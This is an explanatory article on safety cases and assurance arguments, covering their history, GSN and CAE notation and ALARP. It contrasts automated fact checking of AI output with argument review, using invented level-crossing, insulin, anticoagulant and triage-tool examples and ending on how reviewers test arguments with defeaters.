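# Safety cases and assurance arguments for AI-assisted decisions in safety engineering, healthcare and crisis management

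## What is a safety case, and what is it made of?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system can be a reactor, a railway signal, an insulin pump or software that advises a doctor. Someone must explain in writing why the evidence shows that the system is safe, and the limits of what it shows, so test results alone are not a safety case.

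Engineers call the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or fairness, an *assurance case*. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by a working group of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), classes the safety case as one type of assurance case and ties every such case to "a defined application in a defined environment". A pump that is safe when a trained nurse uses it may be dangerous at home, so a safety case for its use on a ward does not show that it is safe for home use.

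### From reactors to other industries

Accidents drove the early history of safety cases. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The UK Parliament's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the law and restricted reactors to licensed sites, exempting the state's own Atomic Energy Authority. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to the same year. Site licence conditions now require safety cases. Condition 23 obliges the licensee to produce an adequate one for any operation that may affect safety, according to *Safety cases*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors.

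The explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 also prompted calls for explicit safety arguments (Hawkins, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). Kelly (2003), of the University of York, described a marked shift across Europe from compliance with prescriptive codes to arguments that developers and operators construct themselves. Instead of following a regulator's rule on how thick a wall must be, for example, a builder has to show that the wall will hold. This approach is more flexible, which is useful because no rule-writer can foresee every design, but somebody has to judge each argument on its merits.

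Other sectors adopted the method at different times. The reading list in *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), includes defence guidance on safety-related software from 1997 and civil aviation guidance for aerodromes and air traffic services from 2006. On the railways, ONR reminds its inspectors that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, wanted safety cases to make staff think hard about how to reduce risk. *How do I structure a safety case?*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), advises rail organisations to explain why they believe their safety activities will manage their risks, and to state who is accountable for each risk. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2010 calling on makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases.

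AI developers have only recently started using safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. They object that much of this work concentrates on the moment of deployment, whereas a traditional safety case covers the system from design until it goes out of service.

### The parts of an argument

Suppose that a road crosses a railway at a place called Mill Lane. Cut down to one paragraph, the safety case for this invented crossing might read:

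> Mill Lane crossing is acceptably safe for trains and road vehicles in normal working. The hazard log has two entries: a vehicle is on the crossing when a train arrives, and the barriers rise before the train has gone. The signal for trains stays red until the barriers are down and a detector finds the crossing empty. The barriers then stay locked until the train has passed. Test reports on the signalling, trials of the detector and a costed study of alternatives support the claim. The case assumes that the log is complete and that train drivers stop at red signals. The claim does not hold while the detector is out of service and an attendant works the barriers by hand.

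Britain's rail regulator, ORR, states in its level crossing principles that signalling controls should leave the crossing clear before a train arrives, and that it should not be possible to reopen railway-controlled barriers until the train has fully passed or stopped short of the crossing.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin named the parts of such an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), and safety engineers still use his scheme. The table follows Hawkins's definitions.

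| Toulmin's part | What it does | Safety case term | At Mill Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the conclusion | Claim | The crossing is acceptably safe in normal working |
| Data | Supports the claim | Evidence | Test reports, detector trials, study of alternatives |
| Warrant | Links the data to the claim | Warrant | If trains wait until the crossing is empty, they cannot hit a vehicle there |
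| Backing | Shows that the warrant is true | Further claims or evidence for the warrant | None given |
| Qualifier | Sets the strength of the claim | Wording of the claim | "Acceptably" |
| Rebuttal | Gives circumstances in which the claim may fail | Exception | The detector is out of service |

The empty row is a weakness because a reviewer would want to know why anyone should trust the signalling to behave in service as it did under test, and the Mill Lane paragraph gives no reason. Toulmin's list also lacks a separate place for assumptions, the statements that an argument relies on without proving them. Safety engineers added one. The Mill Lane argument depends heavily on the assumption that the hazard log is complete, because if a hazard is missing from the log, controlling the two listed there is not enough.

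Experts describe the strength of these arguments differently. Hawkins calls them mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim probable without proving it. The international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is stricter. It requires an assurance case to provide a *sound* argument, one in which the premises are all true and the conclusion follows from them. The two views are closer when the claim itself states the uncertainty. The vocabulary allows this, since a claim can include limits on how uncertain a property is, for how long, and under what conditions. For example, evidence might establish that a detector misses fewer than one vehicle in 100,000, but not that it never misses.

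### Hazard, residual risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Whether harm follows depends on what happens next, and neither entry in the Mill Lane log is a collision. In a level-crossing risk diagram from ONRSR, the Australian rail safety regulator, the hazard is a lack of safe separation between a train and a road vehicle. Stop signs, lighting and good sightlines help prevent this hazard, while seat belts, crashworthy vehicles and ambulances limit the harm if there is a collision. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity.

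*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. For example, a train driver at Mill Lane may still miss a red signal. This risk can't be reduced to zero, so a safety case needs a standard for when it is small enough. In Britain the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase comes from health and safety law, where the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already settled the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). Under that ruling, an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove.

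Some invented figures show how the test favours safety. A road bridge at Mill Lane would cost £10 million and remove risk that the railway values at £200,000 over the life of the crossing. The cost is fifty times the benefit, so the railway can argue gross disproportion and keep the crossing. Extra warning lights would cost £50,000 and remove £40,000 worth of risk. Their cost exceeds the benefit, but not grossly, so the railway has to fit them.

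There is no agreed ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, and people disagree about how to put a price on a life. Some risks are too great to accept whatever the benefit. An author therefore has to argue that a risk is ALARP, and ONR expects nuclear operators to do so in the safety case. Some countries use the term ALARP without the idea of gross disproportion.

### The same case as boxes

Long safety cases are hard to follow in prose, and two diagram notations are in common use. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, with Toulmin as a strong influence. In SCSC's definition, a *goal* (a rectangle) holds a claim, a *strategy* (a parallelogram) describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it, and a *solution* (a circle) refers to an item of evidence. Side boxes hold context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid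 heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of". With indentation in place of the arrows, Mill Lane comes out like this:

- Goal G1: Mill Lane crossing is acceptably safe in normal working.
  - Context C1: In normal working, the signals, barriers and detector are all in service.
  - Context C2: "Acceptably safe" means that the risk from every hazard in the log is ALARP.
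  - Strategy S1: Argument over each hazard in the log.
    - Assumption A1: The log contains every credible hazard.
    - Goal G2: The risk of a train meeting a vehicle on the crossing is ALARP.
      - Assumption A2: Train drivers stop at red signals.
      - Solution Sn1: Signalling test report
      - Solution Sn2: Detector trial report
      - Solution Sn3: Study of alternatives
    - Goal G3: The risk of the barriers rising early is ALARP.
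      - Solution Sn1: Signalling test report
      - Solution Sn3: Study of alternatives

In this notation, a strategy cannot lead straight to a solution. There has to be a goal in between, so the author must say what each piece of evidence is supposed to show. No goal may support itself, directly or indirectly. One solution may support several goals, as the test report does here.

Exceptions are harder to show because core GSN has no symbol for Toulmin's rebuttal. The diagram therefore includes the attendant who works the barriers by hand only by implication, in C1. The 2021 version of the standard added a way to draw challenges to an argument, which safety engineers also call defeaters. SCSC also warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

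Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, manages with three kinds of box. A CAE claim is the same thing as a GSN goal, as Rushby (2016), of the research institute SRI, points out. Definitions and scope go inside the claim:

- Claim: Mill Lane crossing is acceptably safe while the signals, barriers and detector are all in service.
  - Argument: Consider each hazard in the log.
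    - Claim: The log contains every credible hazard (an assumption).
    - Claim: The risk of a train meeting a vehicle on the crossing is ALARP.
      - Argument: Trains wait until the crossing is empty, and no further measure is reasonably practicable.
        - Evidence: Signalling test report, detector trial report, study of alternatives
    - Claim: The risk of the barriers rising early is ALARP.
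      - Argument: The barriers stay locked until the train has passed, and no further measure is reasonably practicable.
        - Evidence: Signalling test report, study of alternatives

The argument here includes the claim that the log is complete. Rushby (2024) would call this a side-claim because it supports the reasoning step and is not directly about the crossing. Engineers could later drop the "assumption" label and add evidence of how they compiled the log.

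How much reasoning an author must spell out is open to dispute. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument box optional and lets an author link a claim directly to its support when the approach is straightforward or familiar to the audience. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety framework for doing much the same thing, with evidence attached directly to a claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Both positions are reasonable for their own examples. It is obvious why a unit test report shows that unit testing is complete, but much harder to see why a set of tests should rule out every novel cyberattack, so the second claim needs an explicit argument.

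### Who writes it, who reviews it, and what they decide

In the British nuclear industry, the *dutyholder*, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the safety case. It can hire outside experts, but the regulator, ONR, expects it to understand the case's assumptions and limits and to involve the people who will use it, including operators and maintenance staff. ONR rewrote its guidance in June 2026 to return to this approach. According to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a case should be a practical document for running a plant safely, not one that exists mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

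Independent reviewers examine the case, and the regulator may too. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, inspectors assess safety cases "in support of regulatory decisions". Those decisions include whether a project may proceed to construction or operation. A further review is held, typically every ten years, to assess whether the plant can keep running. Inspectors should not insist on GSN, CAE or any other notation; they look for a logical argument supported by evidence.

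Elsewhere, the decision-maker may not be a regulator. ISO/IEC/IEEE use the term *approval authority* for whoever is responsible for approving the system. When one company commissions a system from another, that is often the buyer. A buyer of an off-the-shelf product from a single developer, such as a hospital buying a finished AI tool, may have to ask how independent the approver was.

### A case for the system and an argument for one decision

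Mill Lane has a *system-level case*, a safety case that covers a system before and during its use. When software gives advice, people must also decide whether to act on each piece of it. A *decision-level argument* consists of the claims, evidence, assumptions and exceptions behind one recommendation in one situation.

For a hospital program that suggests insulin doses, the top claim of the system-level case might be that the program is acceptably safe for adult inpatients when a nurse checks every dose. Trial results and error rates would serve as evidence, and the hazard log would include dangerously low blood sugar. The hospital would use the case to decide whether to switch the program on.

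Just before lunch, the program suggests four units of insulin for one patient. The claim is now that four units is the right dose for this person at this moment. The evidence is a blood glucose reading from ten minutes ago, and the warrant is the hospital's dosing protocol. The assumption is that the patient is about to eat. There is an exception for failing kidneys, because insulin then stays in the body longer. The nurse may have a minute or two to review this argument, whereas the hospital had months to review the system-level case.

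GSN is a general notation, so it can represent either kind of argument. The ICO's reading list includes a 2012 paper by Ge and colleagues on using GSN to explain decisions in clinical practice.

Neither argument can replace the other. A program with an excellent system-level case will still suggest a wrong dose for somebody, because "acceptably safe" allows for some errors, and a good argument for one dose is very little evidence about the next thousand. The two arguments also depend on each other through their assumptions. If the system-level case assumes that glucose readings are recent, someone on the ward or a check in the software has to confirm this for each patient.

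## How does reviewing an argument differ from checking a fact?

Fact checking tests whether each statement in an answer is true, while an argument review tests whether the statements together are a good enough reason to act. For example, a hospital program that suggests insulin doses could report a glucose reading correctly and still recommend the wrong dose because the reading was an hour too old.

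### How a fact checker works

Most automated fact checkers for AI output work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single statements. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one statement about her birthplace and one about her prizes.
2. A search engine looks for passages that bear on each statement, in Wikipedia, on the web or in a fixed set of documents.
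3. A language model reads each statement beside its passages and judges whether they support it.
4. The program reports the share of statements that have support.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential method for checking facts in AI-written text. The team asked AI models to write short biographies, then scored each biography by the share of its statements that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT averaged 58%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, whose estimates differed from the human scores by less than two percentage points.

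As Min and colleagues state, the score assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement, that every statement matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies come close to meeting these conditions, but treatment plans and hazard analyses often do not.

The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can improve it by writing less. Later measures added recall, the share of the expected content that the answer contains. In a worked example from *FactReasoner* (2025), an answer makes 14 statements and the sources support 6, so precision is 6/14, or 0.43. If a good answer should contain 7 supported statements, recall is 6/7, or 0.86, and the combined score, their harmonic mean, is 0.57. But this recall only counts supported statements, so an answer could reach 7 with trivial facts and omit the one that matters.

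Splitting an answer into separate statements to check can also hide errors. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combines facts about more than one person of that name. Wikipedia supports each statement on its own, so the paragraph scores 100%, even though it would mislead a reader.

### What current checkers can do

Parts of the 2023 method are still in use. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models to be more factual, uses the *FActScore* prompt to judge statements, and in some of its work checks them against the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. Newer systems mostly change how much they split the text and how extensively they search for evidence.

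The program in *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) maps which people, things and dates a sentence links together. It checks a simple sentence as a whole. In a complicated sentence, it checks each link separately, then runs a new search for any link it could not settle. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, this took about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 125 for SAFE, a well-known checker from 2024.

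The checker still makes many mistakes. On the team's main dataset, it caught 56% of unsupported sentences when running on GPT-4o-mini. With the stronger GPT-5.1 it caught 80%, but it also rejected a third of the supported ones. A pass from such a checker is useful evidence that a sentence is supported, but far from a guarantee.

Long research reports are harder to check because the support for one sentence may be spread over several papers. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*DeepFact*, 2026) built an agent that reads the whole report for context, searches for documents, queries each one it finds, and repeats until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. With GPT-4.1, the agent judged 83.4% of 621 test claims correctly, while four older pipelines managed between 52.5% and 58.5%. With GPT-5, the agent reached 87.2%. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because human experts had revised the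 test's answers partly in response to challenges from the same agent.

Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims from their own fields and hid some with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of those hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and reasons from AI agents, they reached 90.9%. So an answer key can take a lot of work to get right, even for plain facts.

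An AI can also cite a real source and report it accurately when the source is out of date, disputed or cherry-picked. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

### Quoting the guideline word for word

Having the AI attach the exact words it relies on can make checking easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well models do this with four American medical guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. A language model used the guidelines to write 222 questions, which included factual questions, patient cases, and questions about how to discuss a choice with a patient.

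All 14 models received the same guideline sections for each question, so a poor search could not put one at a disadvantage. The instructions called for two or three short sentences, with a verbatim quote after every clinical claim. The team then checked whether each claim had a citation, whether the quoted words appeared in the guideline, and whether they supported every point in the claim. Software compared the wording, and a language model judged the support. Two of the study's authors also labelled 70 cases by hand, and agreed with the judging model on 91% and 89% of them.

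The table gives results for seven of the models, as percentages of each model's claims. For the last column, the team looked for the missing evidence in the sections that the model had read.

| Model | Has a verbatim quote | Quote supports every point | Supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
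| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most models could copy quotes accurately, but the quotes often supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin daily from 12 weeks. The quote recommended telling her about low-dose aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. Most of the gaps between claims and quotes were added details like this, and outright contradictions were very rare.

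These figures do not rank the models by medical accuracy. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each of its quotes had more to support, although it also did worse on sentences of similar length. Both models improved when the team asked for a quote that supported every point, Claude Opus 5 from 37.1% to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 88.2%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a fully supported claim may still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe. Their judge received only the question, the claim and the quote, so it could not check what had happened to a real patient since the last blood test.

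### A wrong dose built from true facts

Suppose that a man of 72 is in hospital with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. It is Thursday, and an AI system gives this advice:

> The patient is 72 and has atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulants lower that risk. His creatinine clearance on Monday was 65 ml/min. The standard dose of dabigatran is 150 mg twice a day. Start dabigatran 150 mg twice a day.

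Dabigatran is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood less likely to clot. Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys clear waste from the blood.

A fact checker splits the advice into six statements. The hospital record confirms the patient's age and diagnosis. A guideline supports the two statements about stroke, the laboratory report confirms Monday's result, and the drug's product information gives the standard dose. All six statements pass, so the score is 100%. Some checkers would not assess the final sentence. *ElementCheck*, for example, filters out instructions first because they are neither true nor false. A checker that kept the sentence would find the same dose in the product information and pass it.

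An argument reviewer starts from that last sentence and works out what it depends on:

- **Claim:** Dabigatran 150 mg twice a day is the right treatment for this patient today.
- **Evidence:** His age, his diagnosis and Monday's creatinine clearance.
- **Warrant:** Creatinine clearance guides the dose, and the standard dose suits a man of his age with a clearance of 65.
- **Assumption:** His clearance today is close to Monday's.
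- **Exception:** The claim does not hold if his clearance is below 30 ml/min.

The AI's advice includes neither the assumption nor the exception, so the reviewer has to supply them. Published guidance helps. The UK medicines regulator warns in *Direct-acting oral anticoagulants (DOACs)*, its reminder about the drug class that includes dabigatran, that poor kidney function increases a patient's exposure to these drugs. North Yorkshire CCG's *DOAC Safety Prescribing Focus* (2024), a note for local prescribers, lists a clearance below 30 ml/min as a reason not to give dabigatran. The general limit for the class is 15 ml/min. The regulator also tells prescribers, in *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, to reassess kidney function and dose when function changes rapidly.

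So the reviewer asks whether anything has happened since Monday that could have harmed the kidneys. The nursing notes show that the patient has been vomiting since Tuesday and has drunk very little. The reviewer orders a new blood test, which shows that his creatinine has risen from 90 to 210 micromoles per litre. For adults on these drugs, the regulator recommends the Cockcroft-Gault formula in *Direct acting oral anticoagulants DOACs paediatric formulations*. For a man, the formula is:

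clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg × 1.23 ÷ creatinine

He weighs 70 kg, so Monday's result was 68 × 70 × 1.23 ÷ 90, or 65 ml/min. Today's is 68 × 70 × 1.23 ÷ 210, or 28 ml/min. Today's true figure may be even lower, because creatinine takes time to build up after the kidneys start to fail.

The exception applies, and the patient should not have dabigatran. Switching drugs does not remove the need for a current kidney test. Enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant, also requires a different dose when clearance is below 30, according to Apotex's prescribing information (2019).

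A better fact checker could have caught this if the advice had included the sentence "His creatinine clearance today is about 65 ml/min", because the checker would have looked for a source and found none. But the AI did not write that sentence, so a reviewer has to notice that the advice depends on it. Once the reviewer has added it to the list, checking it is ordinary fact checking.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact checking, discusses the same gap more generally. A claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Here, a busy doctor reads Monday's normal result and infers that the kidneys are still fine on Thursday.

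Research on medical advice suggests that omissions like the one in this invented patient's case are a large part of the problem. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on cases that doctors had referred to specialists, and more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they left out and harm from what they said. All six did worse on omissions, with GPT-5.2, for instance, averaging 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful statements. An Opus model did the scoring and an Opus model was also among the six, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the gap appeared in every model. Checking stated facts cannot detect an omission such as a missing recommendation to repeat a kidney test.

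### Why these decisions have no answer key

Developers often measure AI systems by comparing their answers with a list of correct ones. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can write such a list for safety engineering. He contrasts it with programming, where code either compiles or does not, and tests either pass or fail. He gives three reasons. (His paper goes on to model how an AI's analysis can narrow what engineers look for, which is a separate question.)

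**Correctness depends on context.** Siddique gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients cannot move away quickly, and critical in the home of someone with dementia, who may not understand a warning signal. An answer key that gave "unexpected arm movement" a single rating would therefore be wrong in some settings. The same problem can arise with a single patient, as in the anticoagulant example, where a dose that was reasonable on Monday was dangerous by Thursday.

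**Nobody can verify completeness in advance.** An engineer can confirm that each hazard on a list is real, but cannot test before deployment whether any are missing. Some failures are discovered only through accidents years after the design is final, and companies often keep their incident records private. The Mill Lane safety case therefore had to assume that its hazard log was complete. The dabigatran reviewer has a similar problem. Kidney failure is a well-known exception, but the patient may have a rarer one that nobody thinks to ask about.

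Siddique writes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. A fault tree is a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The engineers will divide the system up differently, go into different amounts of detail and rely on different experience. A program that marked four of the trees wrong for not matching the fifth would measure conformity rather than the quality of the analysis.

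Siddique supports these points with reasoning and examples but no experiment. His point about disagreement looks weaker for some clinical decisions. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, from ordering a urine test to starting a particular drug. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Five different fault trees may also contain much the same dangers, arranged differently.

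A partial answer key is possible when someone fixes the patient's details, lists the options and asks a panel of experts about each. Fixing the details keeps the context constant, and asking narrower questions reduces disagreement. This does much less to make the key complete, because the key covers only the actions and circumstances the panel included, and the patient on the ward keeps changing after the panel has finished. A good score against this key is evidence for a system-level safety case.

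### A proof that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof without these difficulties. A mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Anyone can run the program again. If it accepts a proof about all whole numbers, no overlooked number can later turn out to be an exception, as an overlooked hazard can later cause an accident.

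People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but a proof of pure mathematics assumes nothing about the physical world. The argument for dabigatran relies on facts about the patient. Part of it could be written as logic: doctors must not give the drug when clearance is below 30, the patient's clearance is 65, and therefore this rule does not forbid it. A computer would accept this reasoning, but a proof can't ensure that a clearance of 65 on Monday is still 65 on Thursday.

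Formal methods are still valuable wherever part of an argument is exact. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that takes figures from companies' official filings and passes the arithmetic to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of mathematical conditions is consistent. VeriFin accepted none of 600 false financial claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. Similarly, engineers at Mill Lane could prove that the control software never clears the signal while the detector reports a vehicle, but their safety case would still need evidence that the detector detects vehicles.

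### Can software score the step from evidence to claim?

A program that judged the warrant would cover some of what fact checking leaves out. Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *WarrantScore*, tried this on scientific peer reviews, the comments in which researchers assess one another's papers. An older measure, SubstanScore, counts the share of claims that come with any evidence at all and multiplies it by the length of the review. *WarrantScore* adds three steps:

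1. A language model writes a warrant for each pair of claim and evidence.
2. A second model accepts or rejects it, and the first model tries again after a rejection, up to a limit of three checks.
3. A third model rates the accepted warrant from 1 to 4. A rating of 4 gives the claim full credit, and a rating of 1 gives it a quarter.

On 50 reviews in which people had marked the claims and evidence, *WarrantScore* had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of how well reviewers had backed up their comments, compared with 0.70 for SubstanScore. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores and the human ratings put the reviews in the same order.) On a larger set of 509 reviews, where software marked the claims and evidence, the correlations were only 0.27 and 0.25.

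This is weak evidence that the program can judge reasoning. When the team replaced the warrant ratings with random numbers, the correlation on the small set was still 0.79. On the larger set, the number of words in a review predicted the human ratings better than *WarrantScore* did, at 0.33. One advantage of using the share of claims with good warrants, without multiplying by length, was that it hardly changed when the team padded reviews with repetition, whereas scores that included length rose sharply.

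Mori and colleagues' design gives a claim full credit if the first model fails three times to produce an acceptable warrant, on the theory that any evidence is probably relevant. This would be dangerous in a safety review, where the reviewer should treat those failures as a warning. They also limited their warrants to the common sense that reviewers pick up through experience, which would not have caught the dabigatran error. The warrant in that case was good, but it rested on an assumption that had gone out of date.

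Using AI to write warrants may be more promising than using it to score them. *WarrantScore* describes earlier work by Gupta and colleagues in which two experts accepted 61.7% of the warrants written by GPT-4 and 45.5% of those written by people.

### Why an argument review still needs fact checking

Suppose the laboratory had reported a clearance of 25 on Monday and the AI had written 65. The warrant would look sound, and a reviewer who trusted the figure could approve the dose even if nothing had changed since. A fact checker with access to the laboratory report would catch the error immediately. It can also catch an invented citation, a misquoted guideline or a dose copied from the wrong drug. It can check every answer a system produces, whereas a person who has to open each source will probably stop after a few.

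It therefore makes sense to check the facts first, because there is little point in debating whether the evidence justifies a dose if the evidence is false. Journalists work in a similar order, finding evidence before reaching a verdict. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a competition for automated fact checking, follows their process and this year added the task of writing an article that sets out the evidence and the verdict.

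Fact checking and argument review also require different resources. The agent that Huang and colleagues built costs about $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces that to 21 cents but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%. At the full price, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Reviewing an argument mainly takes experts' time. The dabigatran advice might take a few minutes and a blood test to review, while a system-level case might take months.

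| | Fact checking | Argument review |
|---|---|---|
| Unit checked | One statement | One claim with its evidence, warrant, assumptions and exceptions |
| Standard of success | A reliable source supports the statement | The evidence justifies the action in this situation, and no known exception applies |
| Typical miss | A stale assumption or a missing recommendation | A false figure taken on trust, or a hazard that nobody thought of |
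| Cost | From almost nothing to about a dollar per statement | Minutes to months of skilled work, plus any new tests |

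## How do reviewers test whether a safety argument holds?

Reviewers first make sure that they understand an argument, then look for reasons why it might be wrong. The GSN standard, by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, sets out four steps for doing this. To see how they work, suppose that a hospital wants an AI triage tool, which decides how soon each arriving patient should see a doctor. The developer of this invented tool writes:

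> The triage tool is acceptably safe for adults who walk into the emergency department. It sorts them into "see now" and "can wait". In a trial on 2,000 past records, 200 patients had needed immediate care, and the tool marked 194 of them "see now". A nurse checks every "can wait" decision. The tool has never sent a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room.

### The four steps

The reviewer begins by finding the claims, the evidence, the assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. In a long document this can take so much digging that the working group compares it to "industrial archaeology". The triage case is short, but the reviewer still has to notice three claims that support the main one: the tool catches nearly all urgent patients, a nurse catches the rest, and the tool has never missed a heart attack.

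The reviewer next checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, claims without support, and evidence that serves no clear purpose. Here, only the claim about urgent patients has any evidence. Checking the form requires no medical knowledge, and software can do some of it.

After that, the reviewer asks whether the argument is stated fully enough to be judged. The triage case does not define "acceptably safe" or explain why it is acceptable to miss six urgent patients in 200. In the working group's example, an author claims that a factory press is acceptably safe because a cage surrounds its motor, clutch and drive belts. A reader can't follow this without the intermediate claim that the cage stops the machinery from trapping the operator's hands.

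The fourth step, trying to defeat the argument, takes the most expertise. The working group lists six properties to examine:

| Property | What the reviewer asks | Possible problem in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the support cover the whole claim? | The trial included few patients over 80 |
| Dependency | Are separate lines of support really separate? | The nurse sees the tool's verdict before checking it |
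| Definition | Is the claim too narrow or too loose to be useful? | The claim excludes patients who arrive by ambulance |
| Directness | Does the evidence concern the product itself? | A certificate shows only that the developer follows a good process |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this version and this use? | The developer has updated the tool since the trial |
| Robustness | Would a small change in the evidence sink the claim? | The hospital requires 97%, and the tool scored exactly 97% |

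If the argument fails one step, there may be little point in starting the next. For example, nobody can judge whether the nurse's check is good enough until the developer has said what it consists of. An argument may also look weak because it is badly explained. Reviewers should therefore name the specific problem, because an author learns much more from "lack of coverage" than from "insufficient argument".

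The working group then adds a fifth step, auditing the evidence. The reviewer opens the trial report, confirms that it contains the figure of 194 out of 200, and asks who ran the trial and who checked it. This fact checking can come first when it takes little effort.

Review can begin before the safety case is finished. Early on, the people who will approve the system can at least say whether they see any serious flaw. If they are not available, colleagues who did not help write the case can review it instead. They may be tough reviewers, because the working group remarks that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

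Aviation accidents suggest that reviewers should look hardest at the safety requirements themselves. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements; the faults were in the requirements. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for instance, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of one faulty sensor. Similarly, a reviewer of the triage tool could spend weeks on the trial results without asking what happens to a patient who gets worse in the waiting room.

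### Three kinds of defeater

A *defeater* is any reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that links them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by which of these they cast doubt on.

A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, the developer claims that the tool has never sent a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room, but a hospital incident report from March describes a case where it did.

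An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. For example, if the developer had trained the tool on 600 of the 2,000 trial records, the training data would have included the answers for those patients, so the tool's score would probably be too high.

An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. In the trial, the tool read symptoms that nurses had typed in, but in the emergency department patients will enter their own on a touchscreen. The score of 97% may be accurate for nurses' entries and still be weak evidence of how well the tool will handle patients' entries. The working group's simpler example is the argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling at 80 mph. The premise is true, but the conclusion does not follow if the car is on a private road.

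Sources use the names for types of defeater inconsistently. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes only rebutting and undercutting defeaters. The GSN standard defines those two terms differently in two of its chapters. Its working group admits this and promises to fix it. Reviewers are safer writing down what a defeater attacks than relying on its name.

A nurse can ask the same questions about a single recommendation that a patient "can wait." Does the patient look much sicker than that suggests? Is the blood pressure reading reliable? Is the patient taking a beta blocker, which can keep the pulse slow when it would normally race?

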